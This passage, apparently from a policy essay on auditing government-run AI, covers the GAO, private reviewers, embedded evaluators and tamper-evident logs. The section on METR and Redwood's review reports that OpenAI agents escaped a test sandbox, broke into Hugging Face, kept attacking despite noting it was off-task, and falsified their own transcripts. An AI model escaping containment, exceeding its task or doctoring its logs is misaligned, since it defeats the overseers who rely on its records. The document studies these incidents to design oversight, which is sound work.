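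Chief Justice Burger reasoned that an officer must in practice obey whoever can remove him. If Congress could remove an official who carried out the laws, it would control how he did so, but the Constitution gives the job of carrying out the laws to the executive. The comptroller general was carrying out the law because he had to interpret it, apply it to the facts and tell the president what to do.

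Justice White thought this exaggerated Congress's power. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto, so Congress could hardly use it to coerce anyone. Justice Blackmun would have struck down the removal power, which Congress had never used, and kept the deficit law.

Justice White's dissent in *Bowsher* described more accurately how the office works, but the majority's rule still applies. Congress can let the GAO read a governing AI's log, judge the AI's conduct and publish the result, but it can't let the GAO switch the AI off. *Trump v. Slaughter* makes it hard to protect a monitor inside the executive branch from the president, and *Bowsher* bars a monitor whom Congress can remove from holding executive powers.

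Congress may be able to give an audit some immediate effect. When a losing bidder for a federal contract complains to the GAO, the law normally pauses the contract until the GAO has made a recommendation, though the agency can override the pause for urgent reasons. A federal appeals court upheld this system soon after *Bowsher*. Congress could similarly require a department to suspend a new selection rule in its AI while the GAO examined it, though today's Supreme Court might be less willing to allow that.

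The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) makes recommendations that agencies are expected but not legally obliged to follow, according to the Niskanen Center. Agencies often do follow them, and the GAO credits its work with $62.7 billion in savings in fiscal year 2025. But the Niskanen Center criticises auditors for focusing too much on whether agencies followed procedure and for sometimes reporting years after the damage. It favours the approach of the committee that oversees pandemic relief, which analyses data quickly to flag suspicious claims. An audit office that received an AI system's log every day could do the same and reserve full audits for unusual activity.

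### Withheld appropriations

An executive can reject an auditor's findings, as happened in a dispute over US federal spending. A president who dislikes a programme may try to withhold, or impound, the money Congress has given it. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 requires the president to notify Congress first. Under the Act, the comptroller general reviews these notices, reports any impoundment the president has concealed and can sue to have the money released, as GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains.

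A governing AI could withhold money less noticeably, for example by giving grant applications from certain states low priority until the funds expired, without refusing any of them.

By December 2026 the GAO had found that OMB had broken the Act 12 times since Trump returned to office, according to International Business Times' *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026). WBHM's *The White House rejects a watchdog finding that it's breaking the law* reported that OMB's director, Russell Vought, has called the GAO partisan. The Act contains no penalties. In the Act's first half-century, the comptroller general sued once, in 1975, and the case became moot when the government released the money, according to Columbia Law School's *Appropriated, but Unobligated*.

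The courts have made the GAO's right to sue much more important. In August 2025 an appeals court held that groups that had lost funding could not use the Act to sue, as Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025) reported. The next month the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion in foreign aid. Its emergency order suggested, without settling the question, that perhaps only the comptroller general could bring such a case.

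The GAO had still not sued by mid-November 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump's nominee for comptroller general?*, citing Politico. A spokesperson had earlier called a lawsuit a "last resort", according to MeriTalk's *GAO flags ICA violations remains undecided on lawsuits*. Republican senator Susan Collins wants the GAO to sue but thought its acting head was understandably wary of doing so without Congress's direct approval, according to fedbudgetguy's *Recent developments impoundment rescissions*.

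The comptroller general also has a legal reason to be cautious about suing. The government could argue that suing to enforce a law is itself an executive act, which *Bowsher* forbids the comptroller general to perform. If the Supreme Court agreed, the GAO could no longer even threaten to sue. But waiting is also risky, because the comptroller general must first give Congress 25 days' notice, counted while Congress is in session, and money that a president withholds late in the fiscal year can expire before then. The *Restoring Accountability in Appropriations Act* (Office of Representative Beyer, 2026) would let the House of Representatives sue after a GAO report. Suing would require a House vote, so the bill would help least when the president's party had the majority.

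Congress can also put pressure on its own auditors. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting the GAO's appropriation from $812 million to about $415 million. The Senate did not agree, and Congress left the amount unchanged. A president who can't dismiss the comptroller general might still persuade his party to defund the data specialists who read the log.

### What the auditors decline to judge

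The Impoundment Control Act requires the GAO to consider motives, though only in a narrow sense. An agency may delay spending while it works out how to run a programme, but not because it disagrees with the programme. The GAO does not have to decide whether the president disagrees with the programme because it helps people who voted against him.

The GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* shows the limits of such a test. The department had laid off staff at its civil rights office and at two ombudsman's offices, one for people in immigration detention and one for immigration applicants. The GAO found no violation of the Act, which concerns money. A reviewer using the authoritarian-conduct criteria would have asked whether the department was disabling the offices that checked it.

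Auditors have good reason to avoid that argument. Both parties need to trust their figures, and one party would quickly stop trusting them if auditors accused presidents of authoritarian intentions. An audit office examining the tax AI could publish its figures and the instructions it found, and leave a court or a committee to decide what the government intended.

### The succession

Comptroller General Gene Dodaro retired at the end of 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has been acting head of the GAO since. By law, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three candidates for the post to the president. The search that led to Dodaro's appointment took a year and included interviews with 13 applicants, and the Senate confirmed him unanimously, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*.

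This time the commission never met. In November 2026, shortly before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy at OMB, to lead GAO. A Senate committee approved him 8–7 along party lines on 1 December, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*.

Ueland has promised to be nonpartisan and to consult the GAO's lawyers about staying out of certain cases. He told senators that he had not read the GAO's findings against OMB because he did not want to prejudge them. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, praised him and thought the White House had followed the letter of the law, though perhaps not its spirit. Walker calls the process illegal but has not criticised Ueland personally.

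More than 20 former inspectors general and 540 former GAO employees have objected. The former employees argue that careful work will be easy to dismiss if one party sees the GAO's leader as partisan. Ueland would also take charge of about two dozen open inquiries into the administration's spending (*Trump’s Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury*, The Daily Beast, citing The New York Times). He could decide never to sue OMB, and under the two court rulings perhaps nobody else could sue it.

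The Senate had not voted on Ueland by 1 December. Republican senator Thom Tillis was refusing to let his colleagues confirm him as part of a large batch of nominees, according to Heckman (2026) in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*. If the Senate confirms Ueland, his term will run until late 2041 or beyond, past four presidential elections. The rules that protect a comptroller general from an angry president would also protect him from the new Congress, which could remove him only by impeachment or for a reason listed in the law.

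## Private outside reviewers: the 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents

No president appoints or dismisses the head of a private research group, which makes such groups attractive as monitors when a government is trying to take over its own audit office. But private reviewers have no legal right to records, so they usually see only what the organisation under review agrees to show them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders read a very large log of its AI agents' actions, and they published an unusually frank account of the terms of their access.

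In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its part in the break-in two days later. As with the agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, the company that ran the agents also held the log. A ministry's reviewers would also start with a log held by whoever ran the agents.

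### Who set the terms

The reviewers came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR had just called on AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that it was working with both groups and that they would publish their terms and findings.

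Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own report. They report spending six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the log.

The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. They allowed the reviewers to examine which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, and whether the agents worked together or hid anything. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had encouraged the misconduct. The reviewers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, notes that the reviewers didn't see OpenAI's report before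 publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts that the reviewers read were from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the start of the period. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers a longer period, describing agents that left each other messages in May and intruded further into OpenAI's network until 19 July.

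The review's most important omission was the conduct of people at OpenAI. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using the message board and the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff investigated an alert on 27 June, traced it to agents in the same kind of test and advised that the test need not stop. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this. But because the review covered the AI and not the managers responsible for it, outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own account of who knew what. A review of the tax AI with the same limits could explain why the AI chose the bakers, but could not establish whether the minister knew and let it continue.

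### Finding out what was missing

On the first visit OpenAI gave the reviewers about 80 transcripts it had selected, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. It also gave them 150,000 entries from a message board the agents had set up. The reviewers asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the board's full 1.2 million entries. The reviewers wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

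To measure the gap, they then took random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

Earlier in August, OpenAI had decided against assembling a broader set of transcripts because it would take too long. The reviewers had agreed to continue without one as long as they could tell readers what was missing. After their second draft explained the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search whose terms the reviewers knew. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the others to an agent in the set. They estimated that they now had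 a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

An auditor could use this test on a governing AI by picking 100 stopped benefits at random from the payments office's records and looking for each one in the ministry's log. If she found only 30, she would know the log was incomplete without having to read much of it. The Senate staff who read the CIA's files had no second record to compare them with.

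The test works best when different organisations hold the two records. Here OpenAI supplied both, and the reviewers could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. The agents might also have altered the board, because they had gained enough access to do so by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues thought significant tampering unlikely but could not rule it out.

### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

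Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The three reviewers couldn't read them in six days, so they had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The reviewers checked selected passages by hand and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

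The reviewers disclosed the model's mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The reviewers noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any. A ministry's reviewers would be wise to use a model from a different developer. That was hardly possible here, since OpenAI would have had to send its secret transcripts to a competitor.

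Some agents had learned to falsify the log by making their transcripts show something other than what had happened. An early search for deception missed this, but a later one found at least 96 affected transcripts, more than 7 per cent of the total. All the cases the reviewers found were small, obvious tests. Still, an AI that can alter its own log is a problem for any monitor, even if the people who keep the log are honest.

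### What OpenAI could cut

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the review. The private version had more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the text, and the reviewers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI cut nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

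In a footnote, the reviewers admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by knowing that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They stand by their conclusions. METR can do this work only if AI companies let it in, so it has a reason to be tactful even when nobody asks it to be. An inspector general with a legal right to the records has less need to stay on good terms with the department, though she may worry more about being dismissed.

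Even so, the review produced firm findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. In July, OpenAI said the models broke in to get the test's solutions, but the reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. This suggests that outsiders can improve on a company's first account of an incident.

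The reviewers declined to draw conclusions about whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone else. They found only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to deceive people, but warned that their searches might have missed stronger ones.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates an air crash. The board can subpoena records without the airline's consent, and it publishes its own findings.

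### When a company chooses its auditor

Accountants have long faced conflicts of interest like METR's. The energy company Enron chose and paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000 it paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Enron hid debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts, and Andersen approved the accounts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen, whose staff had destroyed Enron documents, collapsed the following year. A partner who refused to sign the accounts would have risked losing a client that paid the firm about a million dollars a week, though the fees don't prove that Andersen was lenient with Enron.

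Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit and created a public board to inspect audit firms. The act also moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays for its audit.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much depended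 on who chose the auditor. But it is good evidence that honest reporting depends on the terms auditors work under as well as on their character.

### Embedded evaluators

Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company. The table compares five of these arrangements. Its sources are Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) for Anthropic and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* for OpenAI. In each case, the company chose the reviewer.

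| Reviewer | What it sees | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much the same as Anthropic's own risk staff, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design | The public; Anthropic can redact only narrow categories fixed in advance |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Enough for narrow reviews | Anthropic, which must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | The public, in two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence |
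| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's tests of their behaviour, over six weeks | OpenAI, and the public except for results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes some lessons |

METR has much better terms at Anthropic than it had at OpenAI in August. Six of its researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

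Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match the employee-level access that Anthropic gives outside reviewers. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall well short of the pledge, because the reviewers can't read the staff's internal messages and can talk only to certain people. None of the reviewers will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR also has an agreement with OpenAI, but its first assessment covers a single training run.

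Publication was a difficult issue in the negotiations. As late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, though it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

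Reviewers also rely on employees to tell them which records exist. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell reviewers.

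Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a conflict of interest like Andersen's. Anthropic pays Accenture for the review, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

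### The White House accord and two state measures

In late September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Each company picks its own partner, and the accord does not specify how much the auditor sees or who gets the report. A company could satisfy it with an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic, or with one that lets the company approve every word of the auditor's report.

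In Illinois, SB 315 would legally require the largest developers to have an outside auditor check their safety practices, though the developer would still hire the auditor. The version of California's AB 1405 that the state Assembly passed in 2025 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register of them and take reports of misconduct. A court or legislature could choose an auditor from the register, but being listed wouldn't make an auditor independent.

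All these arrangements concern AI companies. A ministry that runs a governing AI on an OpenAI model would be OpenAI's customer, and the ministry's log would be customer data, which such agreements tend to keep from reviewers. METR could review Anthropic for a year without learning which taxpayers a ministry's AI had selected.

### Reviewing a government's AI

A ministry could already invite METR to read its AI's log on the terms OpenAI offered in July. The ministry would choose the reviewers, dates and questions, and redact whatever it considered confidential. Such a review would be nearly useless if the minister had ordered the AI's misconduct.

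Somebody else therefore has to choose and pay the reviewers. A state audit office could hire them and use its legal powers to get them the records. It should exclude firms that want contracts from the ministry, which may rule out many of the large consultancies. The reviewers also need to be able to request more records after they start, as the reviewers at OpenAI did, and to question the officials who gave the AI its instructions.

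For police and intelligence systems, the executive could refuse a private reviewer a security clearance, as it could a court's expert. In the United States, a company can't apply for clearance to hold secret files unless a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it. People who handle some of the most sensitive material must also let the government check what they write about it before they publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted for review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained secrets. The executive could therefore keep out an unwelcome reviewer or delay her report, and a judge should be able to overrule either decision. For tax and benefits systems, strict privacy rules would be enough without a clearance.

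Private reviewers would also need an indemnity. A reviewer who reads a tax AI's log handles information that it is a crime to disclose, and an official she names might sue her. A ministry has lawyers to defend it, but legal fees could bankrupt a small non-profit even if it won. The law should protect reviewers who act in good faith and pay for their defence, unless they leak or sell the data. If the protection were only a clause in a contract with the ministry, the ministry could threaten to dispute it after seeing the reviewers' draft.

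The right to publish could follow METR's terms at Anthropic, which allowed no veto, fixed the categories of redaction in advance, and left METR free to object to redactions in public. "National security" is too broad to be one of those categories unless somebody checks how the government uses it. A judge could settle disputes by a deadline, and a legislative committee, including its opposition members, could receive the full text in the meantime.

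An audit office under a partisan head might hire only reviewers who are unlikely to cause trouble. The law could guard against this by letting the opposition choose one reviewer from a public register.

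## Tamper-evident logs held by several custodians: Certificate Transparency and the Post Office Horizon case

Full access to a log is of little use to a reviewer if somebody has altered it. In Britain's Post Office scandal, the company that built the accounting software also kept its detailed records, and courts presumed that the software worked and convicted hundreds of people based on its figures. Cryptography can make changes to a record detectable, and web browsers have relied on it for years to expose forged certificates. A government could protect a governing AI's action log in the same way, though such records would have solved only part of the problem in the Post Office cases.

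### Who could see Horizon's records

In 1999 the Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in more than 11,000 branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches and generally had to make good any shortfall that Horizon showed. If they couldn't, the Post Office might itself prosecute them for theft or fraud, without the police or the state prosecutor. It secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

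Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, held the full record of transactions. Under its contract, it sent the Post Office extracts, known as audit record query (ARQ) data, on request. *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023) is mainly about these extracts. Subpostmasters couldn't order them and could see only the last few weeks of transactions on their own terminals. Alan Bates, who later led a lawsuit by more than 500 subpostmasters, asked for access to the system to check the data behind a shortfall of about £1,000. Computer Weekly reported that he raised the matter with five area managers in three years.

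The Post Office often didn't order the extracts either. It had promised the MP of Pamela Stubbs, a subpostmaster, that it would fully investigate her losses. The judge in Bates's lawsuit found that the investigation seemed to have consisted of Fujitsu saying there was "nothing wrong with the kit", according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*.

The Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster could not have noticed, and it did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. In 2010 its staff and Fujitsu's met to discuss a bug that had caused errors in the accounts of about 60 branches. According to the meeting notes, those present warned that news of the bug could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data. They also considered having Fujitsu correct the branches' figures remotely, but worried that this might raise questions about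 tampering.

Fujitsu's staff did have that ability, which the Post Office denied for years. In the older version of Horizon, they could insert transactions that looked as if somebody in the branch had made them. The law firm Travers Smith's *The Post Office litigation* criticises the poor controls on remote access and the failure to log it properly. An honest expert with all the ARQ data might therefore still have blamed the wrong person for an entry. The extracts also had faults, which Fujitsu (2024) addressed in a separate part of its submissions to the public inquiry.

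In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) has published a copy of his judgment, which left the subpostmasters' individual claims for later trials. The Post Office settled before those trials took place.

### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act barred computer evidence from court unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission, and the Post Office had argued for the change. Courts in England and Wales now presume that a computer was working properly. If a defendant shows that it may not have been, the prosecution must prove that it was, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

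Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to have such evidence without access to the system. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon at her trial in 2010 but could not prove it, and went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal* uses her trial as an example of this difficulty, which it considers usually insurmountable.

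The UK government blames the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. This explanation has some merit, because under section 69 a signed certificate was often enough to show that a computer was working properly, and a prosecutor willing to hide bugs could probably have found someone to sign one. But if the prosecution has to prove that a system works, a judge has a much better reason to order the prosecution to produce the system's records.

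The government asked for evidence on reform in early 2025 and promised to publish a summary. In February 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment that would have brought back section 69. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law reform group, supported the amendment. In March the members proposed a milder version, which would have removed the presumption but still admitted unchallenged computer evidence. They withdrew it on 10 March, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a transcript. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, said he thought the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules. He cited a letter in which she described stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and said that criminal justice still functioned in those countries.

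The bill became law on 8 May (UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026)) and left the presumption in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, did not discuss computer evidence when it met ten days after the debate (*20 March 2026 minutes* (2026)). Its next amendments, in June, did not change the parts on disclosure, expert evidence or hearsay.

The government wants any reform to cover AI-generated evidence. Until the law changes, a ministry that prosecuted somebody using its AI's log would benefit from the presumption that the computer was working properly. Probable Futures, a research project, proposes that developers and prosecutors have to prove that such a system is reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how people could contest a computer's mistake without proper access to the computer. Even if the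 law gave them access, they would need to know that nobody had changed the records first.

### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks the site's certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that site. Certificate authorities, mostly companies, sign these statements. The browser accepts a certificate from any authority on its list, so one careless authority can endanger every website.

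In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one of them to intercept the Google traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July but didn't disclose it, and the public learned of it in late August after an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning in his browser. Investigators found serial numbers in DigiNotar's systems with no matching certificates, so they couldn't be sure how many forgeries there were. DigiNotar, which had also supplied certificates for the Dutch government's websites, went bankrupt within a month.

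Two Google engineers, Ben Laurie and Adam Langley, responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list certificates. Google's Chrome browser has required it for all new certificates since 2018. A certificate normally needs signed promises from the operators of at least two logs to publish it, usually within 24 hours. An authority can still issue a false certificate for a bank, but browsers won't accept it unless it goes into logs that the bank can search.

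In 2015 Google found a certificate for its own domain that it hadn't requested. A certificate authority owned by Symantec had issued it, and Symantec said it had improperly issued 23 test certificates. Google found more by searching the logs for a few minutes, and Symantec eventually counted more than 2,600. A ministry's first account of what its AI had done would probably also need to be checked against logs.

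Publishing a log does not guarantee that anyone checks it. Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a popular service. The first was in the logs in February 2024, but no one reported the problem until September 2025. Cloudflare, which runs its own log and offers a service that watches for such certificates, admitted that it should have caught these earlier.

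### A log of eight entries

These logs depend on hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The most common hash function, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A log's cryptographic fingerprint is a hash of this kind.

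A custodian could keep one hash of the entire log, but then she would need every entry to check any of them. In 1979, the American cryptographer Ralph Merkle found a better arrangement, now called a Merkle tree. For a log of eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash is left, called the root.

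| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H12345678 |
| Four entries each | H1234, H5678 |
| Two entries each | H12, H34, H56, H78 |
| One entry each | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

Suppose that entry 3 is the tax AI's decision to inspect the baker. She has a copy of the entry, and a custodian has the root. To prove that the entry is in the log, the ministry sends her H4, H12 and H5678. She hashes her copy to get H3 and combines it with H4 to get H34. She combines H12 with H34 to get H1234, and then H1234 with H5678 to get the root. If her answer matches the custodian's, the log contains her entry exactly as she has it. She doesn't have to see the other seven. (To stop her from guessing what they contain and testing her guesses, the software should add a random number to each entry before hashing it.)

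Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of eight (2³) entries needs three hashes, and one of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20. Those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, about as much as a short email.

A custodian also has to check that the ministry has only added entries to the log. Suppose she saved the root of a six-entry log, which the software had calculated from H1234 and H56. The ministry now gives her a root for eight entries, together with H1234, H56 and H78. She combines H1234 with H56, which should give the root she saved. She then combines H56 with H78 to get H5678, and combines H1234 with H5678, which should give the new root. If somebody had rewritten entry 3 in the meantime, H1234 would have changed, and the ministry could not find three hashes that pass both tests.

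### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest ministry could keep two logs, showing the baker one that includes her inspection and the audit office another that leaves it out. Each would pass both tests because each is internally consistent. The baker and the audit office would have to compare roots to discover the deception, and they may never speak to each other.

Independent witnesses can make the comparison for readers. A witness keeps the last root it signed and signs a new one only if the ministry proves that the new log extends the old one. Readers reject any root without enough signatures. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, the ministry needs six signatures to pass off two versions of the log, so at least one witness must sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

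If readers required four signatures, the ministry would need at least three dishonest witnesses. But any two witnesses could then stop the log by going offline, whether on purpose or because of a power cut.

The designers of Certificate Transparency hoped that browsers and other readers would compare roots with each other. This never became common practice, and some newer logs, such as Sigsum, use witnesses instead. Witnessing takes few resources because a witness has to store only the latest root and the number of entries, and never reads the log.

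The ministry should sign each root too. A custodian who holds two signed roots that cannot both be right can then prove that the ministry cheated, even if the other four custodians side with the ministry.

### Hash-linked records in Estonia

Estonia's government started using hash-linked records after cyber attacks on the country in 2007. Its agencies keep their own records, including health records and business registers, and send only hashes to a system built by Guardtime, an Estonian company. Guardtime combines the hashes it receives each second into a tree, links the roots over time, and periodically prints a hash in newspapers such as the Financial Times. If someone changed an old health record, it would be inconsistent with the printed hash, which anyone can look up in libraries that keep the newspaper.

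The agencies exchange data over a network called X-Road. The sender's and the receiver's servers both log each message with a signature and a timestamp. If the tax office requested a journalist's data from the population register and then deleted its own record of the request, the register would still have one. A governing AI's tool calls could leave records at both ends in the same way.

Estonia built these systems mainly to detect intruders and dishonest employees, so they are a weaker test of how well hashes work against a government that wants to hide its own conduct. An agency could fail to register a record, and outsiders who see only hashes would not notice.

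### Five custodians

For a governing AI, the ministry's software could calculate a root every minute and send it to five custodians in different branches of government, each of which would also act as a witness. A year of these roots would take about 17 megabytes, so a custodian could keep them indefinitely. If the Senate staff had received such roots from the start, they could have proved that documents were missing even though the CIA controlled the system they used to read them.

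One honest custodian is enough to reveal a change to old entries, so the government can hide a change only if all five are compromised. Suppose each custodian has a 0.2 probability of becoming compromised, meaning that it would replace its saved roots to suit the government. If these events are independent, the probability that all five are compromised is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000.

If one official can replace all five heads, the custodians are no longer independent. If the probability that he would do so is 0.2, the probability that the government could rewrite the log is at least 0.2, which is 625 times as high as with independent custodians. Even a probability of 0.05 that something compromises all five at once raises the total probability to about 0.0503, and adding a sixth custodian would hardly change it. Five custodians that use the same cloud company or the same software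 have a similar problem, even if the common cause isn't political.

Public roots give some protection even then. Once the custodians have printed a root in newspapers, their successors can't withdraw it, and nobody can change the entries it covers without creating a mismatch. But the successors could still sign false roots from then on. A government that planned to abuse the AI might therefore replace the custodians first, so any sudden change of several custodians should itself worry a legislature.

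### Three keys out of five

The roots reveal nothing about the baker, so a custodian can publish them. The log's contents have to stay private, so the ministry can encrypt them and give each custodian a copy. Someone then has to hold the key, and a single custodian with the whole key could leak everything or refuse to decrypt anything.

In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a key so that any three of five people can recover it and any two learn nothing. His method uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is 7. The software picks two numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x². The custodians receive its heights at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The first three can recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Other groups of three use different multipliers. With only two points, a curve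 can be drawn through any key at all. (In practice the software does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that two shares give no hint about the key.)

A higher threshold for disclosure makes leaks less likely but obstruction more likely. Suppose that each custodian independently has a 0.2 probability of joining an improper disclosure and a 0.2 probability of refusing a proper request.

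| Custodians needed | Probability of a leak | Probability of obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.672 | 0.0003 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.263 | 0.007 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.007 | 0.263 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0003 | 0.672 |

Leaks and obstruction are seldom equally bad. When they are, requiring three of five custodians to agree before opening a record is a sensible compromise. Otherwise, a legislature might let any two custodians open records without names, but require four to release names. This would build the graded access that Chan and colleagues suggest into the log's design.

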